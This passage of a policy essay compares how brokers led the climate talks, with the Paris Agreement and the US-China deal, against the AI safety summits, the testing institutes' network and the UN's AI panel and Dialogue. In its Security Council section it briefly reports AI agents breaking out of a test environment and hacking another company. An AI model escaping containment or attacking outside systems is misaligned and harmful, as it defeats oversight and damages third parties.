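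Fabius also promised that there would be no secret French text. The official working group handed over its own draft after the first week, and he issued revised versions of it on 9, 10 and 12 December. Much of the negotiating still happened in small groups, as it must with nearly 200 parties. Ministers from different regions led consultations on the hardest subjects and reported to a committee open to every country. A delegation outside the room could therefore see what had changed and object before the next draft came out.

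France ended the Paris talks less openly than its reputation suggests. The last draft said that developed countries "shall" set economy-wide targets for cutting emissions, where earlier drafts had said "should". American lawyers feared that the stronger word would oblige Obama to seek the Senate's consent. The secretariat read out the change back to "should" in a list of technical corrections. Fabius then brought down his gavel before Nicaragua, which wanted to object, could speak. Nicaragua was only one country and had seen every draft, whereas Denmark's Rasmussen had hurried past a roomful of unhappy countries that had not seen any.

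In an interview about later presidencies in IÉSEG's *Petro-states and climate negotiations*, Hayley Walker says she thinks a host's national interest matters less than whether it can set that interest aside. She cites the United Arab Emirates, an oil exporter that, as host in 2023, consulted widely and obtained the first decision to mention a transition away from fossil fuels.

### What Washington and Beijing settled first

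Fabius also had an easier deal to broker. Eckersley, in *Rethinking leadership* (2020), traces the core of the Paris Agreement to two papers that the United States submitted in 2013. In them, the United States proposed that each country define its own contribution to cutting emissions, and that these contributions stay outside the treaty text so that they would not be legally binding. The EU wanted countries to propose targets, others to review them for science and fairness, and the revised targets to become binding. At the Warsaw conference that November, governments chose the American approach, which China and India liked because nobody could impose a target on them.

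The old division between developed and developing countries remained. In 2013 China still called it "the very foundation of the Convention regime" and said that attempts to change it would only delay the talks. American diplomats suggested a joint announcement and spent more than a year preparing it. On 12 November 2014, in Beijing, Obama pledged to cut American emissions by 26 to 28 per cent from their 2005 level by 2025, and Xi Jinping pledged that China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030.

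The United States and China had structural power because they emitted about 40 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide, and no agreement could work without them. Nobody made threats or payments in public. For years, each country had cited the other's inaction as a reason to wait. Once both had named a target, India had a weaker excuse for refusing, and Obama could tell Congress that China was acting too.

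The announcement qualified the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities with the words "in light of different national circumstances". The phrase reappeared in the decision of the Lima conference a month later and then, almost unchanged, in Articles 2.2 and 4.3 of the Paris Agreement. It let governments keep the principle while dropping the lists of countries that had accompanied it. All parties must submit a contribution, but China could begin by promising that its emissions would peak, while the United States promised to cut its own. A second joint statement, in September 2015, paired the existing American pledge of $3 billion to the Green Climate Fund with a Chinese pledge of about $3.1 billion for other developing countries. Eckersley sees an indirect acknowledgement of this in Article 9.2, which invites countries not classed as developed to give money voluntarily.

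The announcement explains only part of the agreement. Governments had accepted self-chosen contributions a year earlier, and China went straight back to defending the old division at the Lima talks. Without the joint announcement, governments would probably still have agreed a treaty in Paris, but after a harder fight over who had to do what, and perhaps without India.

Countries other than the two largest emitters, China and the United States, also shaped the agreement. Tony de Brum, the foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, started a High Ambition Coalition that grew to include the EU and 79 African, Caribbean and Pacific states. Its best-known demand was to limit global warming to 1.5°C, which none of the United States, China or the EU had originally proposed. The United States joined the coalition a week into the conference, and the final text commits the parties to "pursuing efforts"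 towards that limit. According to the political scientists Parker and Karlsson, the coalition also helped to secure a review every five years, rather than every ten, as some countries wanted.

### Whom the delegates called leaders

Parker and Karlsson ran the surveys with colleagues, handing out questionnaires at every yearly conference from 2008 to 2015. They collected 3,661 completed questionnaires, a response rate of about 65 per cent. Roughly 42 per cent came from negotiators and other government representatives, and the rest from observers such as campaigners, researchers and journalists. Random sampling was impossible at the conferences, so they filled quotas for each group. They asked which countries, groupings or organisations had "a leading role in climate negotiations", and respondents could write down as many names as they liked, or none. The table gives Parker and Karlsson's figures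 for the percentage of government delegates who named each of the top three.

| Conference | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poznań, 2008 | 58 | 19 | 50 |
| Copenhagen, 2009 | 42 | 47 | 50 |
| Cancún, 2010 | 50 | 48 | 51 |
| Durban, 2011 | 51 | 37 | 46 |
| Doha, 2012 | 54 | 31 | 49 |
| Warsaw, 2013 | 49 | 38 | 46 |
| Lima, 2014 | 51 | 46 | 44 |
| Paris, 2015 | 36 | 48 | 46 |

The American column is the most useful for separating power from leadership. Between December 2008 and December 2009, the share of delegates who saw the United States as a leader rose from 19 to 47 per cent, although the American economy did not grow. During that year Obama replaced Bush and sent American diplomats back into the talks. The share fell again after his climate bill failed in Congress, and recovered as he began to regulate power stations without a new climate law.

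Parker and Karlsson conclude that the United States was the most recognised leader in both Copenhagen and Paris. Among all respondents, 53 per cent named it in Copenhagen and 59 per cent in Paris. But among delegates, whose views Parker and Karlsson consider more important, more named China than the United States in Copenhagen, and the American lead in Paris was two points, too little to mean much in a sample of this kind. Observers named the United States far more often than delegates did, at 67 per cent in Paris. Recognition was also higher among respondents from rich regions. In Paris, 81 per cent of North American respondents and 74 per cent of Europeans named the United States, but only 35 per cent of Africans, who named China more often.

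The question is also ambiguous in a way that no sample could fix. A delegate who writes "China" may mean that China guided the others, or only that nothing could happen without it. Parker and Karlsson reply that answers based on sheer power would be unlikely to vary much from year to year. This argument is convincing for the United States but less so for China, whose score stayed between 44 and 51 per cent throughout, even though its behaviour changed a good deal between Copenhagen and Paris.

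With Mattias Hjerpe, they used the first four surveys to study how followers choose leaders. *Climate change leaders and followers* (2015) finds that anyone who wants to be recognized as a leader must seem devoted to the common good. This mattered more than any of four modes of leadership, which correspond to Young's three kinds and leadership by example. Respondents ranked structural leadership last of the four.

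### Can a threat be leadership?

Eckersley uses this ranking in a wider argument against Young. In her view, his definition lets a powerful state count as a leader when it simply forces the others to comply, because the definition treats their consent as desirable but does not require it. Leadership then becomes another word for domination. She would keep the word for cases that meet three conditions:

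- The leader has more influence on the result than the other parties do.
- The leader shows commitment to a purpose that the parties share, which need not mean pure altruism.
- The followers consent, and have some real opportunity to withhold their consent.

On her account, a state that resorts to coercion has failed to persuade, so the states it coerces are not its followers. She does not object to money as such. Calling climate finance a side payment overlooks that developing countries regard it as something rich countries owe them, and that it lets them do what they already want to do.

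By these standards, Eckersley finds that the United States led between 2013 and 2015 and that China mostly did not. American leadership was "transactional", meaning that the United States put together a package that different groups could accept but did not change what they wanted. China was a "defensive co-operator" that sided with a bloc of like-minded developing countries. Poorer and more vulnerable states wanted each country's target to be reviewed, and China opposed this. It shared the lead only briefly, with the joint announcement and in the last days in Paris.

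She adds that China had a better record at home than the United States. It was building renewable power on a huge scale, and one assessment judged its target a fair share for a developing country, while the American target fell well short. She thinks China acted mainly for domestic reasons, such as dirty air and energy security, and did not want to lead the world. Meanwhile, its state banks were putting 66 per cent of their overseas lending for power generation into coal. *The EU and China in the climate regime* summarises the work of Jilong Yang, who is more generous to China. Yang thinks that between Copenhagen and Paris it moved towards seeing itself as a leading power, although it still responded inadequately to what others expected of it.

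Eckersley is right that a party under threat is not a follower, but her own test for consent is weak because she counts the absence of objections in the final session as evidence of consent. That includes grudging silence from states that think a bad agreement is better than none. An island state that may disappear under the sea has little freedom to refuse, no matter who asks. The chairman also decides how long to wait for objections, as Nicaragua discovered.

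The survey is also weak evidence for her case against threats. It defined structural leadership as "the ability to provide resources and inducements", so respondents were ranking offers of help and money, which she accepts, and not threats. It is also doubtful that people accurately report what moves them. Few delegates would tell a researcher that their government follows whoever pays, yet 110 developing countries made their contributions for Paris conditional on financial support. The year before, the United States, Japan and European governments had lifted the Green Climate Fund past its first target of $10 billion, which very likely made a difference.

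Side payments have rescued climate agreements before. After the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol, the protocol could enter into force only if Russia ratified it. In May 2004 the EU dropped its objections to Russia joining the World Trade Organization, and Russia ratified the protocol that autumn. In the ozone case, China and India joined the agreement after rich countries promised a fund.

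Market pressure is harder to fit into Eckersley's scheme. The EU now charges importers of goods such as steel and cement for the carbon emitted in making them, less any carbon price already paid abroad. A foreign government can keep the revenue at home by setting its own carbon price. Rudyk and Sydoruk (2025), in *EU Leadership in Climate Diplomacy*, count this as structural leadership because the EU uses the size of its market to change what others do. Exporting countries never agreed to the charge, so Eckersley would presumably call it coercion, at least where the EU is their main customer. The policy can be both. Such pressure can make a government act, as the trade clauses in the ozone treaty did, but it creates no loyalty to the rules, and the government may stop acting when the pressure stops.

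### The American withdrawals

Obama's negotiators designed the Paris Agreement so that he could join it without the Senate's approval. The national targets are not legally binding, and his administration argued that the binding parts were consistent with duties the Senate had accepted in 1992. The administration also hurried to bring the agreement into force before he left office, partly to make withdrawal harder. The agreement took effect on 4 November 2016, four days before Donald Trump won the election.

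A US president acting alone can withdraw from a treaty that a predecessor joined the same way. Trump announced the first US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement on 1 June 2017. The agreement's notice periods delayed it until November 2020, and the United States rejoined under Joe Biden three months later. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump ordered a second withdrawal, which took effect a year later. In January 2026 he also announced that the United States would leave the 1992 convention and the IPCC.

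When the United States first left the Paris Agreement, no other country followed, so the agreement did not depend on American membership to survive. But it lost the government that had done most to bridge divisions between the others. China stayed in but, in Eckersley's judgement, did not try to take on that role. At the 2018 conference, the United States joined Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait in refusing to "welcome" an IPCC report on 1.5°C of warming. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *A New Climate* describes a country that has since turned against its own climate innovations and is trying to get others to do the same. ECFR's *The power of partnerships* (2025) recommends that Europeans respond by offering developing countries the easier access to European markets, shared technology and better finance they have asked for.

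The EU gave up binding targets largely because the United States could not accept them. China and India would have resisted binding targets anyway, so the EU conceded less than it seems. But the American commitment lasted only as long as one party held the White House, and the treaty kept the weaker terms after the United States withdrew.

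## The AI summits since Bletchley Park

When Britain called the first international summit on AI safety in 2023, it had no existing treaty, secretariat or negotiating mandate to build on. The climate conferences have all three, and these stay the same when the host changes each year. Britain also had little material power over AI, because American and Chinese companies build nearly all frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The hosts so far, Britain, South Korea, France and India, have had to act as brokers between the American and Chinese governments, which they could not compel.

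| Summit | Main text | Signatories | United States | China | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | signed | signed | signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministerial statement | 27 countries and the EU | signed | did not sign | signed |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | about 60 countries and organisations | refused | signed | refused |
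| New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | 86 countries and 2 organisations at first | signed | signed | signed |

### One declaration for Washington and Beijing

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced the first summit in June 2023 and held it on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre. He invited governments, the heads of AI companies, researchers and a few campaign groups. More than 100 trade unions and other organisations complained in an open letter that Sunak had left out the people whom AI would affect most.

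The invitation to China was more contentious. Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, publicly asked him to withdraw it, and he replied that a serious strategy had to at least try to include all the leading AI powers. China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, who appeared on stage at the opening with Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary.

Britain got both the United States and China to sign the Bletchley Declaration largely by limiting what they had to discuss. The declaration dealt mainly with the safety of frontier AI. It left out military uses and the American controls on chip exports to China, which Washington had tightened two weeks earlier. It warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but did not oblige any country to act, and each country could classify risks according to its own laws and circumstances. Officials had settled the wording before the summit,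 and Britain published it on the first day, so no delegation could publicly hold out for concessions there.

The British also included China only on the first day. On the second, Sunak met a smaller group of mostly allied governments and companies, which agreed that governments should help test new models before and after release. China was thus recognised as a power whose consent mattered, and the United States could sign a text with China without discussing access to American models in front of Chinese officials.

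This counted as a formula, and it came from the host, but it did not change either government's position much. Joe Biden had signed an executive order on AI two days before the summit, and China had published its own proposal for global AI governance in October. Two weeks after the summit, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California to hold talks on AI. The two governments would probably have agreed to talks without Sunak, but they might not have signed a common text on catastrophic risk that year. In terms of the earlier example, X and Y had agreed that doing nothing might leave each of them 3 worse off, but had not started to discuss options 1 and 2.

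The governments also backed a scientific assessment that became the International AI Safety Report, which the House of Lords Library has used to brief members on how people might lose control of AI. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute, a public body that would test models.

### Seoul and the companies' promises

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. The leaders of ten countries and the EU, all friendly with Washington, adopted the Seoul Declaration by video link. Ministers from a wider group met the next day. They promised to work out at what point the risks of a frontier model would become severe without safeguards, and to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France. China took part in the ministers' meeting but did not sign their statement.

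The companies made more specific promises. Sixteen of them, and later twenty, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu AI. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the French summit, stating what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. Each also agreed not to develop or release a model if it could not do this. But each company set its own threshold and judged for itself whether its models had crossed it.

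Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published such frameworks before the Seoul summit, so its effect is easier to see on the other companies. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published theirs in the first ten days of February 2025, though xAI's was a draft. They very likely timed this for the French summit, which opened on the 10th. Several other signatories, including Mistral and Zhipu, missed the deadline, and nobody penalised them. The promise still proved more durable than most summit texts, since California wrote a similar duty for the largest developers into law later in 2025.

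### Paris and New Delhi widen the agenda

France dropped the word "safety" and called its meeting the AI Action Summit. Emmanuel Macron and Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister, chaired it on 10 and 11 February 2025, with participants from more than 100 countries. The programme covered jobs, culture, AI in the public interest, global governance and trust in AI. The final statement called for wider access to AI and mentioned AI's energy use, but did not include the risk thresholds that ministers had promised in Seoul. France also launched Current AI, a foundation for public-interest projects, with an initial $400 million.

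The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration, for different stated reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned the conference that too much regulation could kill the AI industry. The British government said the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

Better French drafting would probably not have won over the Americans. Donald Trump had cancelled Biden's executive order on his first day in office, three weeks earlier. The American position on the seabed had changed in much the same way when Ronald Reagan took office. Britain's refusal looks more avoidable. Britain complained that France had moved away from the subject of the first two summits, although many observers suspected that the British also did not want to stand apart from Washington.

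India's summit in February 2026 went further in the same direction. Its declaration had seven pillars, or "chakras", and its motto was a Sanskrit phrase meaning welfare and happiness for all (ThePrint, 2026). This time the United States, Britain, China, Russia and the EU all endorsed the text. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counted 86 countries and two international organisations as endorsers. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* puts the later total at 91 and lists respect for national sovereignty among the text's themes.

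Winning such broad support meant leaving concrete commitments out of the declaration, which contained only voluntary initiatives such as pooling research capabilities across borders. Michael Kratsios, Trump's technology adviser, had told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI, and his government endorsed the declaration a day later. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes a week that brought a lot of investment but few binding commitments. The summit disappointed some who had hoped that middle powers could gain more say over a technology dominated by a handful of American and Chinese companies.

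There were good reasons to widen the agenda. A country with no frontier AI company has little to gain from a meeting about testing models built elsewhere. It may care more about access to computing power or whether AI works in its languages. Any agreement that needs such countries' support will have to offer them something, as the ozone treaty did with its fund.

A package deal like the one on the law of the sea might have offered poorer countries computing time in return for their support for common testing rules. The Paris and New Delhi texts instead cover both access and safety without making either depend on the other, so nobody had to give up anything to sign.

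### The institutes drop the word "safety"

The national institutes have continued working together between summits. Their network began in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Neither China nor India belongs to it. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

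The members also changed their names. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It belongs to the Commerce Department, but PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the White House recently had the center's staff answer informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence.

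The network still has the same ten members, and its work is technical. The members met in Seoul in July 2026, around the time they completed their first guide to good practice. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the guide, which is for independent evaluators and covers how to define what a test is for, choose suitable benchmarks, keep records and make results comparable.

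Test results need to be comparable because the same model can look safe in one laboratory and dangerous in another. Suppose one institute gives a model a single attempt at each of 100 hacking tasks, and it solves 20. Another lets it use software tools and try each task ten times, and it solves 60. Both results are correct, but a government that wants to restrict models that solve more than 50 would allow this one based on the first result and restrict it based on the second. Under the guide, evaluators should therefore control these settings and work on elicitation, which means trying to get the best performance out of a model. The members plan to work next on AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own.

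A treaty on frontier AI would need such methods, just as the ozone negotiators needed a common measure for different gases. The United States has stayed in the network and influenced its work. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, writes that the consensus in San Diego reflected many of the American center's efforts, and that the center will "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. The members have not agreed on what a government should do when a model fails a test, which may be one reason the network has survived.

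### Geneva and the Manchester Compact

Switzerland will host the next AI summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust". Albert Rösti, a member of the Swiss government, announced the dates at a UN meeting on AI and said that Switzerland wanted to emphasise the participation of developing countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). Fabiola Gianotti will be responsible for carrying out the summit's aims, as La Télé's *Sommet sur l'IA 2027 à Genève* (2026) reports. Until 2025 she led CERN, a physics laboratory shared by many governments.

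Britain has meanwhile moved its efforts to the G20, a forum of large economies that includes the United States and China, and holds its presidency in 2027. In a speech to the UN General Assembly in September 2026, Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister that summer, offered Britain as an "honest broker" for global AI standards. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Burnham* quotes him describing Britain as America's closest ally, with deep ties to the EU and working relations with China, India and Brazil. Stan (2026) reports in *'Rise to this moment'* that Burnham also announced an AI defence partnership with the United States. The partnership may help him in Washington, but it gives Beijing a reason to doubt his neutrality.

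On 30 November, Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement. He had just received a letter from the AI Security Institute about this risk. He proposed a "Manchester Compact", for which the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four elements:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
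- Developers tell governments and the public what they know about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves the public, for example in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Almost any government could endorse the first and last elements as aims. The middle two would require companies to disclose information and admit inspectors. Most of the leading companies are American, so the United States would have to accept more outside scrutiny than any other country. Burnham also offered other countries the expertise of the AI Security Institute, a modest side payment that Britain is able to make. The institute is to publish proposed standards before the G20 leaders meet near Miami in December 2026.

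Before Burnham named his compact, the United States had made clear that it opposed new global rules. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) reports that in September Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", a position that contrasted even with Xi's. Politico's analysis of the British plan, summarised in Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), lists American reservations and Chinese ambitions among the obstacles. Burnham might find more support elsewhere. The day before his UN speech, Norway and Finland had launched their own call for international control over AI, and more than 20 countries joined, including Germany, Canada and Ireland. He could build a coalition of the willing from such countries, but if the governments that host the leading companies stayed out, they would be the blocking coalition that Young described.

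The United States also used its 2026 G20 presidency to build opposition to a plan like this. Before ministers met in North Carolina in September, a White House official said that Washington would ask members not to build new institutions for governing AI, according to The Next Web's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026). The ministers agreed on *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (G20, 2026), which favour existing sector rules, limit new ones to gaps in the law and "preserve national sovereignty". The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) reports that leaders are due to adopt the principles at the Miami summit. Burnham would then begin his presidency with a new G20 text that conflicts with such a plan.

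Burnham's position at home is not much firmer. Breese (2026) found the government struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover (*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). Burnham wants an international agreement before he introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This brings Britain close to what Liefferink and Wurzel call a symbolic leader, though the label is a little harsh, since Britain has spent more than most governments on testing frontier models.

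### Can a host for one year do a broker's work?

Tolba had led UNEP for twelve years by the time of the Montreal conference, and he could keep a disputed proposal on the agenda from one session to the next. The AI summits have had nobody in that position. Ministers promised common risk thresholds in Seoul, but the host of the summit nine months later had other priorities and dropped the subject.

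The hosts' governments also change. Sunak lost office eight months after Bletchley Park, and Burnham is the second prime minister since. Shortly before Burnham took over, Manthorpe reported in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that AI was not a priority for Burnham. He has since changed his mind, but Barker (2026) suspects in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* that Burnham's timetable could shift too. The Manchester summit is due in November 2027.

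A chair can succeed in a short term. France produced the Paris Agreement in its single year in charge of the climate talks, but it took over a negotiating mandate and a draft that others had worked on for years. Tolba went from his first proposal to the signing in Montreal in less than five months, though he too built on earlier rounds. Eleven months would be enough for Burnham to broker a text if the main governments already wanted one, but not to create that demand, and even Tolba had depended on American support.

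Burnham's model, according to Politico, is Gordon Brown, who chaired the G20 in 2009 after the financial crisis. Brown had two advantages. Every large economy was already in trouble, so governments could see the consequences of failure, and the London summit set up the Financial Stability Board, whose permanent staff in Basel continued the work after he left office. The G20 has no permanent secretariat, so a compact on AI would need a similar body to keep work on the drafts going and check what governments and companies had done. The network of institutes could do some of this if its members gave it staff and a mandate and found a way to include China. But turning it into a standing body would conflict with the American request that the G20 build no new institutions for AI.

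## The United Nations negotiations on AI

Every government can take part in the UN's talks on AI, as it could in UNEP's talks on ozone. The process began in October 2023, a few days before the Bletchley Park summit, when UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed an advisory body of 39 experts. Governments have since created a scientific panel and a yearly meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but they have not agreed on any rules for AI.

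### From an advisory body to the Global Digital Compact

The advisory body published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. It recommended a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, a fund for poorer countries and a small AI office inside the UN, but did not propose an agency with powers of its own. The experts hoped to turn "a patchwork of evolving initiatives into a coherent, interoperable whole", according to the text reproduced in Digital Watch's *Governing AI for Humanity*. After a draft leaked that summer, Kerry (2024) argued in *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly of the UN's blueprint* that the UN should concentrate on giving more countries access to AI rather than build a superstructure over networks that were already working.

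On 22 September 2024 governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of non-binding commitments on digital technology, in which they decided to create the panel and the Dialogue. China worked closely in these talks with the Group of 77 (G77), the bloc of 134 developing countries. China promoted strict sovereignty and a leading role for states, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025).

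It is hard to say who deserves credit for the two institutions. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, credit the advisory body's report with helping to create them, and add that their own organisation had proposed such a panel to the advisory body. But the final report came out three days before governments adopted the Compact, after they had negotiated the text. The experts' influence must have come mainly through their interim report of December 2023 and through Amandeep Gill, Guterres's technology envoy. Gill, an Indian diplomat who had chaired UN talks on autonomous weapons, ran the office that supported both the advisory body and the Compact negotiations. Many people were already calling for an "IPCC for AI", and Gill and Guterres put the idea to governments when governments had to accept or reject it.

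### What the diplomats traded

The Compact left nearly all the details open. In November 2024 the president of the General Assembly asked two ambassadors, Maritza Chan Valverde of Costa Rica and Héctor Gómez Hernández of Spain, to lead the talks on those details. The ambassadors could not impose any terms, but they wrote the drafts. The table shows how the text on two of the disputed points changed during 2025.

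| Text | Who chooses the panel | What the Dialogue should lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 19 March | Secretary-General names 20 experts; Assembly elects 40 advisers | a summary by the co-chairs |
| First revision, 15 May | a committee of 20, half elected by states and half named by the Secretary-General | a declaration adopted by the Assembly |
| Second revision, 4 June | Secretary-General recommends 40 people; Assembly appoints them | a chapter in the review of the Compact |
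| Third revision, 24 June | the same, with at most two people per nationality | an Assembly resolution on AI governance |
| Fourth revision, 17 July | the same, with at most two people per affiliation | a declaration negotiated by governments |
| Final text, 26 August | the same, with at most two people per nationality or affiliation | "common understandings" on priorities |

Negotiators disagreed over whether the panel's scientists would answer to the Secretary-General or to governments. Hi-Network's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) describes the first proposal, which would have given each side its own committee. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) explains that the second proposal added an appointment committee and a new "Plenary on AI" that would meet twice a year. In the draft that the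 UN (2025) published on 4 June, the facilitators replaced all this with a single list that the Secretary-General would draw up and the Assembly would approve, and every later round kept this procedure.

The limit on nationality matters because so many leading AI researchers are American or Chinese. With at most two members from any country, a panel of 40 must include at least 20 nationalities. Under the July version, 20 American universities could in theory have supplied all 40 members, although that draft also called for geographical balance.

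Governments also limited what the panel may do. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), it writes one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. Its co-chairs hear governments' views up to twice a year. But governments do not approve the report line by line, as they do the IPCC's summaries, so they can disown it more easily.

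The developing countries' main demand was practical help. In mid-June the G77 and China could not support the draft and wanted arrangements to help developing countries write their own AI policies and laws, according to Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025). The draft's only reference to such help was then the phrase "capacity gaps". In the version that the UN (2025) published a week later, on 24 June, the facilitators expanded this into a clause on access to AI applications, high-performance computing and skills, and added another on open-source models. The bloc joined the consensus in August. Iraq, speaking for it in the G77's *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025), praised the facilitators' "tireless efforts and dedicated leadership".

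This sequence of objection, new wording and consent is reasonable evidence of brokering, though any competent facilitator would probably have made the same concession. The concession also cost little, since the resolution provides no new money. It directs the Secretary-General to support both bodies "within existing resources" and invites governments, companies and foundations to contribute voluntarily.

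Leaving out military AI was a concession to governments with large armed forces, which would hardly have accepted a wider scope. The Compact already covered only non-military matters, and from June the drafts explicitly limited the panel and the Dialogue in the same way. Global Partners Digital objected that many systems have both civilian and military uses, which is true of every frontier model. For example, an AI that finds flaws in software can help people repair them or exploit them in an attack.

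The last dispute was over whether the Dialogue should produce anything that governments had negotiated. On 17 July Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) put their fourth revision under a silence procedure, so it would pass unless a delegation objected by 1 p.m. the next day. Like the automatic cuts in the ozone treaty, this rule puts the burden of acting on opponents. A delegation evidently objected, because the UN's *Letter from the President of the General Assembly* (2025) includes a fifth revision dated 1 August. The fourth revision had called for "intergovernmental negotiations to elaborate a declaration", but the final text calls for "consultations to agree on common understandings". The paragraph with this wording had contained the main substantive change in the July draft, according to CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025).

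Some of the pressure against a negotiated outcome came from civil society groups. In Derechos Digitales' *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue*, they argued that governments should not use the Dialogue to regulate AI among themselves, because this would duplicate work elsewhere in the UN. They feared that states would exclude everyone else. But the weaker clause also suited any government that wanted no new rules.

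The Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus on 26 August 2025. Governments had already promised to create both bodies, so they would have agreed on some version of them without Chan and Gómez. The two ambassadors deserve credit for a workable way of choosing the panel and for finishing in time to launch the Dialogue that September.

The consensus ended in February 2026, when the United States asked for a recorded vote on the 40 people Guterres had picked from more than 2,600 candidates. Only Paraguay joined it in voting no, according to Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026). The Assembly appointed the panel over American objections, but it cannot make American companies disclose anything to it. The developing countries had faced the same limit with the mining companies in the law of the sea talks.

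### The first Dialogue

The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 60 ministers attended, and 163 countries sent delegations. The co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, had spent six months consulting governments and others and received over 1,500 written submissions. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry et al., 2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

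Guterres made his own proposals at the meeting, including a pledge on child safety, a global fund for AI and a network for training and cooperation. He also called for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify them, according to a UN transcript. The resolution does not mention frontier AI, so this call went beyond what governments had asked the Dialogue to discuss.

The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and liberty. The EU stressed independent science and warned against a race to the bottom. China expressed its position partly through the joint statement of the G77 and China, and partly through the statement of a group promoting AI capacity-building, which China and Zambia founded in 2024. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) points out that neither statement mentioned human rights. The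 EU, Australia and Uruguay did mention them, but Japan also left them out, so the split was not simply between rich and poor countries.

The co-chairs published an 18-page summary on 8 September. They saw "emerging convergence" in four areas, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists:

- AI could do a great deal for development if countries weigh the risks and build up their own abilities.
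- Gaps in computing power, data and skills still decide which countries benefit.
- Governments must protect human rights, and children in particular, throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Hardly anyone would dispute these statements, and none of them obliges a government to do anything. The co-chairs acknowledged that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance.

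The EJIL: Talk! analysis identifies access to technology as the theme most likely to produce real commitments. A fund could then play the same role as the Multilateral Fund in the ozone talks. But rich countries paid into that fund because China and India could have undone the ozone treaty by making more refrigerators. Most developing countries have no comparable way to undo an agreement on frontier AI. Paying them would win their support and make the agreement fairer, but testing or limiting frontier models depends most on the consent of the United States and China.

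### The Security Council and the second Dialogue

On 23 September 2026 France, which held the presidency of the UN Security Council, called the Council's first meeting devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable AI. France argued that AI is a matter of international security because it spreads dangerous expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry. In July, AI agents built by OpenAI had broken out of a test environment and hacked another company. Trump's adviser Michael Kratsios nevertheless warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (NYU Center on International Cooperation, 2026) describes China's position as the opposite. Unlike the General Assembly, the Council can bind states, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions.

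The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. On 16 October 2026, the Assembly's president appointed Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea as its co-chairs. South Korea co-hosted the Seoul summit and belongs to the network of national testing institutes, so Cha's appointment could help connect the UN talks with both.

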